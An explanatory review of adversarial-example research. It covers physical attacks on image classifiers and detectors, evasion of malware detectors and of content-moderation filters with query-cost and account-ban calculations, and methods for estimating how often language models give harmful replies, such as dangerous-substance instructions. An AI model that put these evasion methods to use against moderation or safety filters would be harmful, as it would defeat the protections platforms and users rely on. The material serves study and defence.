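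Athalye and colleagues made 1,000 adversarial images and tested each under 1,000 random combinations of scaling, rotation, shifting, brightness change and noise. Inception v3 gave the attacker's label in 96.4% of cases on average. For 200 simulated 3D objects, the average was 83.4%, though the rate was much lower for some objects.

They then printed two objects in 3D and took 100 photographs of each from many viewpoints. The classifier labelled a turtle "rifle" in 82 photographs, gave another wrong label in 16 and recognised the turtle in 2. It labelled a baseball "espresso" in 59, gave another wrong label in 31 and recognised the baseball in 10. It labelled unaltered prints of both objects correctly every time. The patterns worked even though the 3D printer reproduced colours poorly. The optimization had included random colour errors.

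Making a pattern work over more views generally required a larger change to the object, and the pattern is not guaranteed to work for views outside T. The simulated camera distance ranged only from 2.5 to 3.0, a factor of 1.2, whereas Lu and colleagues had tripled the distance in their test. The printed turtle is therefore much better evidence about viewing angle than about distance.

### Stickers on stop signs

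In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) tested a wider range of distances. They also averaged the loss over many views, but included real photographs of road signs taken at different distances and angles, because simulated transformations might miss some physical effects. They confined the changes to the sign itself and penalized colours that a printer couldn't reproduce. In some tests they covered the whole sign with a printed poster, and in others they added stickers that resembled graffiti or abstract art.

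The researchers built two classifiers, one trained on American signs and the other mainly on German ones. For the laboratory tests, they photographed each altered sign from 15 combinations of angle and distance, with distances between 5 and 40 feet. For the drive-by tests, they filmed the sign with a phone while driving toward it from about 250 feet away at up to 20 miles per hour, then classified every tenth frame. They counted an attack as successful only if the classifier returned the chosen speed-limit label.

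| Altered stop sign | Classifier | Laboratory success | Drive-by success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster | American signs | 100% | 100% |
| Graffiti stickers | American signs | 66.67% | not reported |
| Abstract art stickers | American signs | 100% | 84.8% |
| Abstract art stickers | German signs | 80% | 87.5% |

The classifier classified every frame of the unaltered sign correctly. The attack succeeded in 84.8% of the sampled frames, so a simple majority vote over the approach would return the attacker's speed limit. The graffiti stickers failed from five of the 15 positions, and four of those five were only five feet from the sign. The failures were clustered, and the independent-frame calculation ignores this kind of dependence.

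Eykholt and colleagues had cropped each image around the sign by hand before classifying it. When they tried less exact, partly random crops on the art stickers, the rate at which the classifier gave the attacker's chosen label fell to 70% on the American classifier and 60% on the German one. The classifiers still gave a wrong label in 90% and 100% of cases, respectively. Less exact cropping therefore reduced the attacker's control over the label much more than it helped the classifiers recognise a stop sign.

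### From classifiers to detectors

In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (October 2017), Lu, Sibai and colleagues ran two detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on Eykholt and colleagues' images and videos. Both detected the altered signs about as well as ordinary ones. Lu and colleagues argued that close cropping removes most of the effect of distance and angle, whereas a detector's boxes are inexact, so the pattern's position within them keeps shifting. They also noted that the classifiers took inputs of only 32 × 32 pixels, which may have made them easier to fool.

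Lu and colleagues tested signs that Eykholt and colleagues had designed to fool two small classifiers. The signs' failure on YOLO and Faster R-CNN shows that the attack did not transfer to those detectors, but it doesn't show whether signs made for the detectors would have fooled them. Lu and colleagues did not claim that detectors were immune.

Lu and colleagues also pointed out that if a pattern stays adversarial as its size and two viewing angles vary, the error set must contain a three-dimensional "sheet" of images near that pattern. They questioned why a network's errors would match the geometry of a camera, and thought it more likely that cropping had removed most of the variation. Athalye and colleagues' turtle, which fooled a classifier in 98 of 100 photographs, is strong evidence that such sheets exist. They can exist even if the network's errors don't follow camera geometry in general,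 because the optimizer can search a vast number of patterns for one that works across the views.

Two months later, in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, three of the same researchers (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017) built patterns that fooled both YOLO and Faster R-CNN, including on physical objects, though this took large changes. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) confirmed that the original kind of sticker was not enough to fool a detector, and extended Eykholt and colleagues' method to make a detector miss a real stop sign. It also introduced inconspicuous stickers that made a detector detect stop signs where there were none. *ShapeShifter* (2018) fooled Faster R-CNN with altered stop signs. A person would probably notice the changes but still read the signs correctly.

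These results answered the question Lu and colleagues asked in July 2017. An attacker who knows the model can make an object that the model gets wrong in most of the views the attacker planned for, so changing viewpoints and camera noise are not a general defence. The results don't establish how conspicuous the object has to be or how well it works on a model the attacker can't examine. The experiments measured only labels and detections, so tests on commercial road-sign systems are needed to show whether a car would act on the error.

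### Printed attacks in 2025 and 2026

Recent physical tests give no single success rate. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports consistently high success for printed patches placed in real scenes. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (Yan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a printed patch can hide a pedestrian from a detector whose internals the attacker doesn't know, and describes earlier methods as often unstable when physical conditions change. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) likewise calls it "non-trivial" to keep a patch working in realistic conditions.

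Optimizing over transformations is still standard in these attacks. The clothing in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) has a repeating pattern, so that some of it faces the camera from any side, and the optimization also simulates how the cloth deforms. The study reports that one set of clothes defeated several defences in physical tests.

*Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) summarizes results from older attacks. A printed patch from 2017 fooled a classifier 93% of the time from one metre, compared with 98% to 99% digitally. In a 2021 attack, a translucent sticker on the camera lens made a detector miss 42.3% of stop signs.

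Printed attacks have worked much less well when photographed from the air. In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) designed decals for the flat upper surfaces of vehicles to disrupt models that analyse images taken from almost directly overhead. They printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours to find out which ones their printer could reproduce, and restricted the optimization to those. They also removed any detail too fine for the camera. At the ground resolution they give, a decal two metres wide is only about 36 pixels across, so most of a fine pattern would never reach the model.

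In simulation, the attack succeeded 12.1% of the time. The physical test with printed decals detected no effect, but the upper limit on the success rate was 13.3%, so the test couldn't rule out that the decals worked as well as in simulation. Shrestha and colleagues cite two other overhead studies in which attacks were much less effective or much more difficult in physical conditions, and one in which the attack also worked physically.

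They also compared each decal with a control of the same size, because covering part of a vehicle can itself confuse a model. In simulation, the adversarial decals beat the controls by at most 2.6 percentage points on any of the four object detectors, and much of the apparent success against detectors came from having any object on the vehicle. Eykholt and colleagues had compared their stickers only with clean signs, which leaves open whether covering the sign caused some of the errors. This is less of a concern for their main results, because a plain sticker would be unlikely to make a model repeatedly predict one particular speed limit, but it matters for tests that count every missed object as a success.

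## What it takes an attacker to find and submit a misclassified input

A misclassified input close to an image matters for security only if an attacker can find it and submit it to the system. The researchers who made the altered road signs usually had full access to the models and could photograph their signs as often as they liked. Few attackers have these advantages. Serban, Poll and Visser (2020), in *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition*, warn that a threat model, which describes an attacker's goals, knowledge and abilities, may not apply to any real attacker.

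### Five action spaces

In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues reviewed the research on defences and objected that most of it assumed an attacker who receives a random test image and may change it only slightly. They proposed sorting attackers by what they can submit.

| Action space | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable change | A given input, with changes that no person can detect | None found |
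| Content-preserving change | A given input, changed in any way that keeps its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that a person would take for a real input | An innocent-sounding voicemail that gives a voice assistant a command |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries a required message or function | Spam, or malware that still works |
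| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

Viewers of the pirated boxing match want the pirate to succeed, so they will tolerate odd cropping or a wide border. In the voice assistant example, the attacker gains little by making the recording sound innocent unless someone who might become suspicious is listening and the device does not confirm the command aloud.

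Spammers can write their messages from scratch, so there is no original to measure a distance from. The same is true of the voicemail and stolen-phone attacks. For these attackers, the distance from a correctly classified input to the nearest error has no obvious meaning. They need to know how many of the inputs they can produce are misclassified, and how easily they can find those inputs.

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service where an attacker would need to make an imperceptible change, and found no compelling case. A less noticeable change can help an attacker because it is easier to deny and may go undetected for longer. But if an imperceptible change fails, the attacker can usually make a visible one or start from a different image.

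An attacker who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign could subtly alter the sign or knock it over. Designing a subtle alteration takes effort and expertise, and the result may not work on the system in the car. Knocking the sign over takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. Designers of self-driving cars must plan for missing signs anyway, since signs blow over in the wind.

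This comparison is convincing if the attacker wants to cause trouble at one junction. It is weaker if the attack has to last, because other drivers will notice a fallen sign and someone will probably report it. An altered sign that people still read correctly could stay up much longer. Unlike a missing sign, it could also make the car detect a speed limit, as Eykholt and colleagues' stickers did.

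Gilmer and colleagues also had doubts about the altered cheque, which Graese and colleagues had treated as a possible exception to their reassuring results. If a machine misreads the amount, a bank teller who compares the image with the transaction will reverse the payment. A forger may therefore do better with a traditional forgery that fools the teller too.

### The case for studying small changes anyway

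Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote the paper, added a footnote defending research on small changes as useful basic research that may later have implications for security. When he and his colleagues introduced the test in 2014, they meant it as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate. An image very close to a labelled photograph should have the same label, so researchers can test a model on millions of new images without labelling them by hand.

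Researchers hoped that solutions to the toy problem would also work on harder ones, but so far they mostly haven't. For example, Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST network to resist changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. Gilmer and colleagues reduced its accuracy to 0% by changing only background pixels, by any amount, which left the digits readable. They also tried drawing a line across the digit at a random angle. This attack requires no knowledge of the model, and it found an error after a median of six queries.

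Serban and colleagues argue that adversarial examples are worth studying even if nobody ever attacks a model, because they show that the model isn't robust, which may keep it from being used in some fields.

There is also a good security reason to test small changes, because an attacker who can make large changes to an image can also make small ones. A model that fails the test is therefore vulnerable to that attacker too, but one that passes may still fail when the attacker adds a border or a line, or crops the image.

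### Errors that no file or program can contain

Attackers cannot use part of the error set because inputs must arrive in a particular format. For example, if someone alters an 8-bit image, such as Goodfellow's panda, and saves it as an 8-bit file, any change of less than half a brightness level is erased.

Suppose an attack shifts all 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 colour photograph by 0.4 of a level. Saving the file rounds every value back to the original, which erases the attack. But if the model is linear and its weights are all the same size, shifting 40% of the values by one full level has the same effect on the score, and the l2 length of the change rises by a factor of only 1.58. Rounding therefore prevents an attacker from submitting the misclassified inputs closest to the original, but it is only a small obstacle to one who can make a slightly larger change.

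Rounding can cause more trouble during the search. Attackers who see only the model's labels often have to compare distances to a thousandth of the brightness range or less, but two different 8-bit images differ by at least 1/255 of that range. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (*Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, 2023) had to use coarser steps when they attacked a commercial detector of adult images. Their median change was 32 levels, compared with 8 on models they ran themselves. They thought rounding was the likely reason, although the commercial model may also have been harder to fool.

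Malware has to keep working after an attacker changes it. *Do You Think You Can Hold Me?* (2022) contrasts editing a program, which requires a clear understanding of its structure, with editing the list of numbers that a detector computes from it. Editing the list is much easier, but the result may not correspond to any possible program.

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, turned this distinction into a formal framework. The feature space contains the lists of numbers that the model receives, and the problem space contains the real objects. A realistic attack must satisfy four constraints on the object:

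- The attacker must have the means to make the change. For example, it may be possible to add code to a program but not safe to remove any.
- The object must still do what the attacker needs it to do.
- The change must survive any processing before classification, such as the removal of unused code.
- The object must look plausible to a person who inspects it.

Meeting these constraints usually changes other features as well. If the original object has features x and the attacker wants to change them by δ, the real object ends up with

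x + δ + η

where η stands for the side effects. For example, suppose a detector flags any program with a score above zero, and a malicious program scores 1.0. Two harmless-looking features would each lower the score by 0.6, so an attack on the numbers alone reaches −0.2 and succeeds. But if the code that produces the first feature also brings in another feature worth 0.3, the real program scores 0.1 and the detector still flags it.

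Pierazzi and colleagues proved that an attack on a real object can exist only if an attack on its features exists within the limits the object imposes. The reverse doesn't hold in general, but it does if the attacker can set the features to any permitted values, as with the pixels of an image file.

#### Android malware in practice

These constraints can be much easier to meet than they seem. Pierazzi and colleagues tested an attack on DREBIN, which detects Android malware from features such as permissions and web addresses. They used about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018, roughly a tenth of them malicious, and assumed the attacker had full knowledge of the detector. Their software added code from harmless apps to malicious ones and kept that code from running, so the malicious behaviour stayed the same.

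The ordinary detector caught 5,330 malicious apps in the test set, and a hardened version caught 4,108. The attack produced an undetected variant of every one of these apps, except those that caused errors in the researchers' tools. Modifying an app usually took less than 100 seconds and never more than 2,000. The researchers checked that the modified apps installed and started on a simulated phone, but they couldn't test every function.

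The hardened detector had looked safer in earlier tests because it forced the attacker to change more features. The attack still worked, and the modified apps looked about as normal, judged by properties such as their size, as those that evaded the ordinary detector. The number of changed features was therefore a poor measure of the attacker's effort. However, both detectors examined the code without running the app, so the results don't apply directly to products that also monitor how a program behaves.

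### What a search costs

An attacker who tries inputs at random needs 1/p attempts on average to find a misclassified one, where p is the error rate. At an error rate of one in a million, that is a million attempts.

If an attacker can compute the model's gradient, the number of steps needed to find an error depends mainly on how far the nearest one is from the image. For an error rate of one in a million under noise of standard deviation 0.1, the half-space formula gives a distance of 0.48. Ten gradient steps of length 0.05 are enough to cross a flat boundary at that distance. Real boundaries curve, so the search may take tens of steps. If the error rate falls to one in a billion, random trial takes a thousand times as long, but the gradient search needs only two more steps.

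Gilmer and colleagues cite the two-spheres experiment, in which an attacker could reliably find errors even when the model misclassified fewer than one random point in 100 million. In the main text, they argue that a larger volume of errors among the inputs available to an attacker should only make a classifier less secure. Goodfellow, one of the coauthors, disagreed. He replied that the volume is irrelevant in most cases, and that it matters more whether errors are easy to find, work on many models and can be repeated.

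His example was the fast gradient sign method, which produces a single altered version of each image. Together these altered images have no volume, yet most undefended models misclassify nearly all of them. Volume is therefore a poor guide to how much work a guided search takes. These images may well lie inside much larger misclassified regions, so the example doesn't show that attackers can easily find small, isolated ones.

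#### Scores, labels and transfer

A score-based attacker can see the model's confidence scores but not its internals. They can estimate the gradient by changing one input value at a time, but this takes about 150,000 queries for a single step on a 224 × 224 colour photograph, so practical methods need shortcuts. Debenedetti and colleagues question whether any system used for security would reveal its scores.

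A label-only attacker sees only the model's final decision, such as whether a website accepts a picture. The attacker usually starts with an image that already gets a wrong label and moves it step by step towards the image they want to submit, while keeping the label wrong. The Boundary Attack of 2017 needed more than 100,000 queries to reliably find small changes that made a model mislabel ImageNet photographs. Later methods cut the number of queries by a factor of 10 to 1,000.

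In Debenedetti and colleagues' tests on an ImageNet network, HopSkipJump needed 1,752 queries to reach a median l2 distance of 10. That is about 6.6 brightness levels per value if the change is spread evenly over a 224 × 224 photograph. RayS, a method designed for the l∞ norm, needed 328 queries to reach a median change of eight levels.

With more queries, an attacker can get closer to the original image. Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, compared several label-only attacks on 500 ImageNet photographs. In one test, each attack could make roughly 6,700 queries, assuming half of them returned the original label. On one network, HopSkipJump reached a median l2 distance of 2.24 and a newer attack, CGBA, reached 1.21. A distance of 1.21, spread evenly over the image, changes each value by only 0.8 of a brightness level, so saving the image as an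 8-bit file could interfere with the change.

A transfer attack needs no queries to the target before the final submission, but its success depends on how similar the attacker's model is to the target. The attacker could train a closer copy on the target's labels, but would first have to submit many examples to be labeled.

### When some queries cost more than others

Counting queries makes sense if the attacker pays a fixed fee for each one. A content filter is different, because submitting an ordinary holiday photograph has no consequences, while submitting a prohibited picture can get an account suspended. Debenedetti and colleagues call a query flagged if the system classifies it as prohibited, and propose this measure of cost:

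cost = (all queries × basic cost) + (flagged queries × extra cost of a flag)

At least half of the queries in the tested attacks were flagged. This is partly because many attacks find the model's boundary by binary search, which repeatedly tests the midpoint between an accepted image and a flagged one. With 10,000 possible positions, a binary search takes about 14 queries, and about half of them are flagged.

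An attacker can instead start at the accepted image and move towards the flagged one in small steps until a query is flagged. This can take thousands of queries, but only one of them is flagged. A compromise is to take up to 100 large steps and then up to 100 small ones, which results in two flagged queries. Debenedetti and colleagues used this principle to build "stealthy" versions of existing attacks.

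The table gives their results for a median l2 distance of 10. The totals for the stealthy versions are calculated from the reported increases, and the last three columns use their cost formula with a basic cost of 1 per query.

| Attack | All queries | Flagged queries | Cost if a flag adds 10 | Cost if a flag adds 1,000 | Cost if a flag adds 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 9,731 | 4,975 | 59,000 | 5.0 million | 49.8 million |
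| Boundary Attack | 4,555 | 3,843 | 43,000 | 3.8 million | 38.4 million |
| Sign-OPT | 2,873 | 1,528 | 18,000 | 1.5 million | 15.3 million |
| HopSkipJump | 1,752 | 953 | 11,000 | 1.0 million | 9.5 million |
| Stealthy OPT | About 1.7 million | 686 | 1.7 million | 2.4 million | 8.5 million |
| Stealthy HopSkipJump | About 1.1 million | About 610 | 1.1 million | 1.7 million | 7.2 million |

Debenedetti and colleagues estimated from Facebook's and Twitter's published rules that a flagged query should count as 1,000 to 10,000 ordinary ones. OPT makes the most queries of the four original attacks, but its stealthy version has a lower total than ordinary HopSkipJump if each flag counts as 10,000 extra queries. Stealthy HopSkipJump has a lower total than the ordinary version once each flag counts as more than about 3,300 extra queries. That threshold is within the estimated range, so which version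 of HopSkipJump is better depends on details that platforms don't publish.

Choosing between the standard and stealthy versions is much easier for l∞ attacks. The stealthy version of RayS cut flagged queries from 244 to 103 and raised the total only from 328 to about 390. It costs the attacker less overall even if a flagged query costs only twice as much as an unflagged one.

#### Ordinary queries are not free

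Salmani and colleagues objected that the stealthy attacks treat unflagged queries as if an attacker could make any number of them. By their figures, stealthy HopSkipJump makes about a million unflagged queries for every 100 flagged ones. If a platform suspends an account after ten violations, 100 flagged queries would get ten accounts suspended. But X limits each account to 2,400 posts a day, so an attacker who opens a new account whenever one reaches the limit would need about 400 accounts for the unflagged queries.

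Debenedetti and colleagues' own figures imply fewer unflagged queries, about 190,000 for every 100 flagged, which would still require nearly 80 accounts under the same rule. The number of accounts also depends on how quickly the attacker wants to finish. With ten accounts, an attacker could post a million images in about six weeks.

Salmani and colleagues therefore designed attacks that give flagged queries more weight than ordinary ones. The greater that weight, the smaller the steps the attacks take from the accepted side. The attacks also estimate the boundary's direction from points mostly on that side. When each flagged query counted as 1,000 ordinary ones and the total was limited to the equivalent of 250,000 ordinary queries, these changes reduced HopSkipJump's median distance on one network from 23.72 to 12.28. When each flagged query counted as only two ordinary ones and the limit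 was 10,000, the distance barely changed, from 2.24 to 2.13. The new attacks also outperformed stealthy HopSkipJump when flagged queries had extremely high weights, including when only flagged queries counted.

### Rate limits and watching for repeated queries

Even the improved attacks may attract too much attention. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) argues that a few hundred flagged queries are more than enough to alert a defender, who can then slow the attacker down, block the source or bring in a human reviewer. A strict site could ban an account at the first prohibited upload, so an attacker with 100 flagged uploads would lose 100 accounts.

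Attackers can respond to limits on each account by buying more accounts. This makes the attack more expensive but still possible, unless the platform can recognise that the accounts belong together.

A defender can also look for series of very similar queries. Debenedetti and colleagues mention two published defences that do this, but did not design their attacks to avoid them. Their stealthy attacks would probably be easier to catch this way than the original attacks, because a step-by-step search sends long runs of almost identical images. Spreading the images over many accounts doesn't help the attacker if the defender compares uploads across the whole platform.

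Transfer avoids a long series of queries to the target, because the attacker can do all the searching on another model and submit only the result. An attacker can also start from a transferred example and use queries only to improve it, which may reduce the number needed. Neither approach helps if the available models are too different from the target.

### Assessing an attacker's access

To judge whether a misclassified region is within an attacker's reach, a defender can work through five questions:

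1. **Permitted inputs:** Which inputs can the attacker produce and submit, and does the model get any of them wrong? If it doesn't, the other questions don't matter.
2. **Knowledge:** Does the attacker have the model itself, its scores, its labels, or only a similar model?
3. **Queries:** How many will the search take, how many will be flagged, and what does each kind cost?
4. **Repeatability:** Will a successful input work again, and will it help with the next attack?
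5. **Cheaper alternatives:** Could the attacker get the same result without searching for an adversarial example?

Someone who wants to post a prohibited picture on a social network that checks every upload must submit an ordinary image file whose content stays recognisable, but the change can be visible. The 32-level change that Debenedetti and colleagues needed against the commercial detector is therefore acceptable in this content-preserving attack. They describe such changes as noticeable, but the pictures kept their prohibited content.

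The attacker knows only whether the site accepts each upload. Adversarial examples made on another model are worth trying first. If each attempt has an independent 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one of seven works is 79%. If each has only a 5% chance, that falls to 30%. The true chance is probably lower, because examples made on the same model tend to fail together.

If transfer fails, the attacker can use a label-only search. Against the commercial detector, ordinary RayS took 225 queries to reach a median change of 32 levels, and 172 of them were flagged. The stealthy version took 311, with 79 flagged. In both cases, the change was still larger than 32 levels for about half of the pictures. Debenedetti and colleagues assumed that an attacker would abandon an account after seven violations, the point at which Meta first restricts posting. The ordinary attack would then use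 up 25 accounts and the stealthy one 12. The account totals are estimates, because the detector they attacked was a paid service that didn't penalise prohibited images.

The attacker needs the finished file to get through only once, and has already tested it during the search against whatever processing the site applies. The file may keep working until the site updates its model or blocks that file. But the attacker has to start the search again for each new picture.

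An attacker who doesn't mind which prohibited picture gets through can skip the search and upload different ones until the site accepts one. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack. If the filter misses one prohibited picture in 80, it will flag 79 uploads on average before it accepts one, the same number as in the stealthy search. With a higher error rate, uploading unaltered pictures results in fewer flags than the search. An attacker who needs to post one particular picture can't do this, but can try cropping it, adding a border or drawing lines across it. If more than one in 80 of these edits gets through, this method also results in fewer flags than the search.

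## Rare failures of language models over many queries

A language model reads a text, called the prompt, and writes a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The most popular models answer so many prompts that even a very rare failure, such as a reply explaining how to make a poisonous gas, will eventually occur without anyone searching for it. The volume of the error set largely determines how often such failures happen, although it matters little to an attacker who can follow a gradient.

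### What a region means for text

Unlike a pixel's brightness, a word can't be changed by a small amount. A tiny edit to a sentence, such as adding "not", can reverse its meaning, while a complete rewording can preserve it. Researchers therefore have no agreed measure of distance for text comparable to the l2 or l∞ norm. It is easier to state the size of a failure region as the probability that a prompt drawn from a stated distribution produces the failure.

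Chatbots usually choose each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so the same prompt can get 9,999 harmless replies and one harmful one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the chance that a given prompt produces a certain behaviour the prompt's elicitation probability. The overall failure probability p is the average elicitation probability over the distribution of prompts. If p is one in ten million, one prompt in ten million could always cause the failure, or every prompt could cause it once in ten million replies. The failures form a region of prompts in the usual sense only if some prompts are much more likely to cause them than others.

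A failure probability is hard to interpret without knowing the distribution of inputs. Zhao (2026) points out in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* that two people can use the same program and face different failure probabilities, because one may often enter inputs that trigger a fault and the other hardly ever. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used one language model to generate random strings of tokens as prompts, and estimated how often 12 others responded with extremely long replies. The estimates varied substantially with both the distribution of prompts and the model tested. They present these estimates as a way to compare models under controlled conditions, not as a measure of how often the failure happens in use.

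### How many failures to expect

If N queries are independent and each fails with probability p, then

P(at least one failure) = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

and the expected number of failures is N · p. For a failure probability of one in ten million:

| Queries | Expected failures | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 10 million | 1 | 63% |
| 30 million | 3 | 95% |
| 1 billion | 100 | Practically 100% |

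If a model's probability of failure on each query, p, is 1 in 10 million, a developer who tests it on 10,000 prompts will almost certainly see no failures, but a billion user queries will produce about 100. By the 3/n rule, a test of 10,000 prompts with no failures shows only that p is probably below 3 in 10,000, which would still allow up to 300,000 failures in a billion queries.

The expected number of failures is easy to confuse with the chance of at least one. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that receives a million queries a day and fails on one in a million. It produces one harmful reply a day on average, but on about 37% of days it produces none.

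Even much larger tests can miss rare failures. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user message, and had a newer OpenAI model write the next reply. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. Their threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour was about 0.003% of replies, and a failure just below that rate would still occur almost 30,000 times in a billion replies.

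For known kinds of misbehaviour, the predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, for a behaviour that occurred 35.2 times per 100,000. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, such as how the model's tools behaved. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Users' earlier prompts were therefore a fairly good substitute for their later ones, at least between successive versions of the same product.

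### Estimating probabilities too small to sample

Importance sampling reduces the number of queries a tester needs. The tester draws prompts from an altered distribution that makes failures common, and gives each failure a weight to correct for this:

weight = (probability of the prompt originally) / (probability of the prompt in the altered distribution)

Suppose a model fails whenever a prompt contains a certain word, which appears in one prompt in a million. The tester changes the distribution so that the word appears in half of the prompts, and keeps everything else the same. Each failure then has a weight of 0.000001/0.5, or 0.000002. If 500 out of 1,000 prompts fail, the estimated failure rate is 500 × 0.000002 / 1,000, or one in a million. Plain sampling would need a million prompts on average to find one failure.

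In practice, the tester doesn't know which words cause the failure. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared two kinds of methods for estimating how often it occurs. Importance-sampling methods use the model's gradients to find tokens that make the failure more likely. Activation-extrapolation methods run the model only on ordinary random prompts, fit a distribution to its internal numbers (activations) or final scores, and calculate how often that distribution would produce the failure.

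The best extrapolation method, quadratic logit decomposition, splits each recorded activation into a part that makes the failure more likely and a remainder. It treats the two as independent and combines every such part with every remainder, so 65,536 samples give about 4.3 billion combinations.

Wu and Hilton tested very small models, with one, two and four layers. They counted it as a failure when the model chose a particular token as the most likely next one. The prompts came from eight artificial distributions, such as random English words or pieces of Python code. They ran about 4.3 billion random prompts from each distribution to measure the true probabilities, then picked target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times.

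Importance sampling did better than extrapolation on average. Of the two importance-sampling methods, the simpler one, which treats each prompt token separately, did better on the smaller models, while the one that accounts for combinations of tokens did better on the larger models.

This ranking depends partly on how Wu and Hilton scored the methods. Many estimates were exactly zero, which their score couldn't handle, so they first adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which a developer wouldn't have. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the comparison with a score that accepts zeros. For the rarest tokens, the importance-sampling methods often found no failing prompt and returned zero. A new method applies the multilevel splitting that Webb and colleagues used on images to the model's activations.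 It came first on two of the three models and roughly tied with quadratic logit decomposition on the third. Quadratic logit decomposition tends to overestimate, so it beat the new method when the score penalized underestimates much more heavily.

An estimate of zero from a search is weak evidence that a failure region doesn't exist. Wu and Hilton give the extreme example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled code that nobody knows how to reverse. It's easy to calculate how often a particular code should appear, but practically impossible to find an input that produces it. The opposite is usually true of attacks on image classifiers, where errors are too rare to find by random sampling but easy to find by deliberate search.

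#### Rare replies to a fixed prompt

Other work from 2026 keeps the prompt fixed and estimates how often randomly sampling the model's tokens leads to a bad reply. Angell and colleagues asked five models 313 harmful questions. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of them when it always produced the most likely token. When its tokens were sampled at random and it answered each question 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74.0% of the questions. Angell and colleagues also estimated such probabilities by shifting the model's activations so that it produced harmful replies more often, then weighting the results as in importance sampling. This method matched plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies.

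In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) changed the model's weights instead, and estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion. On GPT-2 Small, an old model with about 120 million parameters, 95% of their estimates for events rarer than one in ten million were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true value. The largest model they tested had 2.6 billion parameters. Both methods need access to the model's internals, so an outside tester couldn't use them on a commercial chatbot.

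For models that fail on roughly 0.1% to 0.01% of inputs, *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) reports estimates of the failure rate with a standard error of about 1% of that rate. Plain sampling would need about 10 million to 100 million queries to reach the same precision.

### Forecasting from a small evaluation

Jones and colleagues tried to predict the worst prompt in a large deployment from the worst prompts in a small test. They measured the elicitation probability of every test prompt, including those that had produced only harmless replies, and extrapolated from the ten highest.

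The extrapolation uses extreme-value theory, the statistics of record highs and lows. Jones and colleagues transform each elicitation probability e into a score, ψ = −log(−log e), and assume that the highest scores follow the tail of a Gumbel distribution, a standard model for extremes. Under this assumption, the score that one prompt in n exceeds increases linearly with log n.

Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts shrinks the exponent of the worst prompt's elicitation probability by the same factor. If the worst of 100 prompts has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst of 1,000 has 10⁻⁴, the exponent has shrunk by a third. The forecast for the worst of 10,000 prompts is then 10^(−2.67), or about one in 460, and for the worst of 100,000 it is 10^(−1.78), or about one in 60.

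The main experiments used prompts asking for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Another model wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance. Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 of these prompts to forecast the worst elicitation probability in deployments of 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. Overall, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Among misuse forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% were. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

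The average error was still a factor of about 50. If this covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, the remaining 28% were wrong by a factor of more than 3,000 on average, though mostly where the probabilities were tiny. To save computation, most of the tests measured the probability of one exact sentence. In a smaller test that counted any reply containing a key word, the forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the worst elicitation probability would exceed one half.

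Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one failure when each prompt gets a single reply:

1 − (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂) … (1 − eₙ)

The chance of at least one failure across many queries can be high even if no single prompt is likely to cause one. If 100,000 prompts each have a one in 50,000 chance of eliciting the failure, the chance that at least one does is 86%. A developer who looked only for prompts that reliably cause the failure would find none.

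The longest extrapolations covered about three orders of magnitude, while going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion user queries would span six. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to larger deployments, but checking this directly would require a test as large as the deployment.

### Brittle strings and reworded questions

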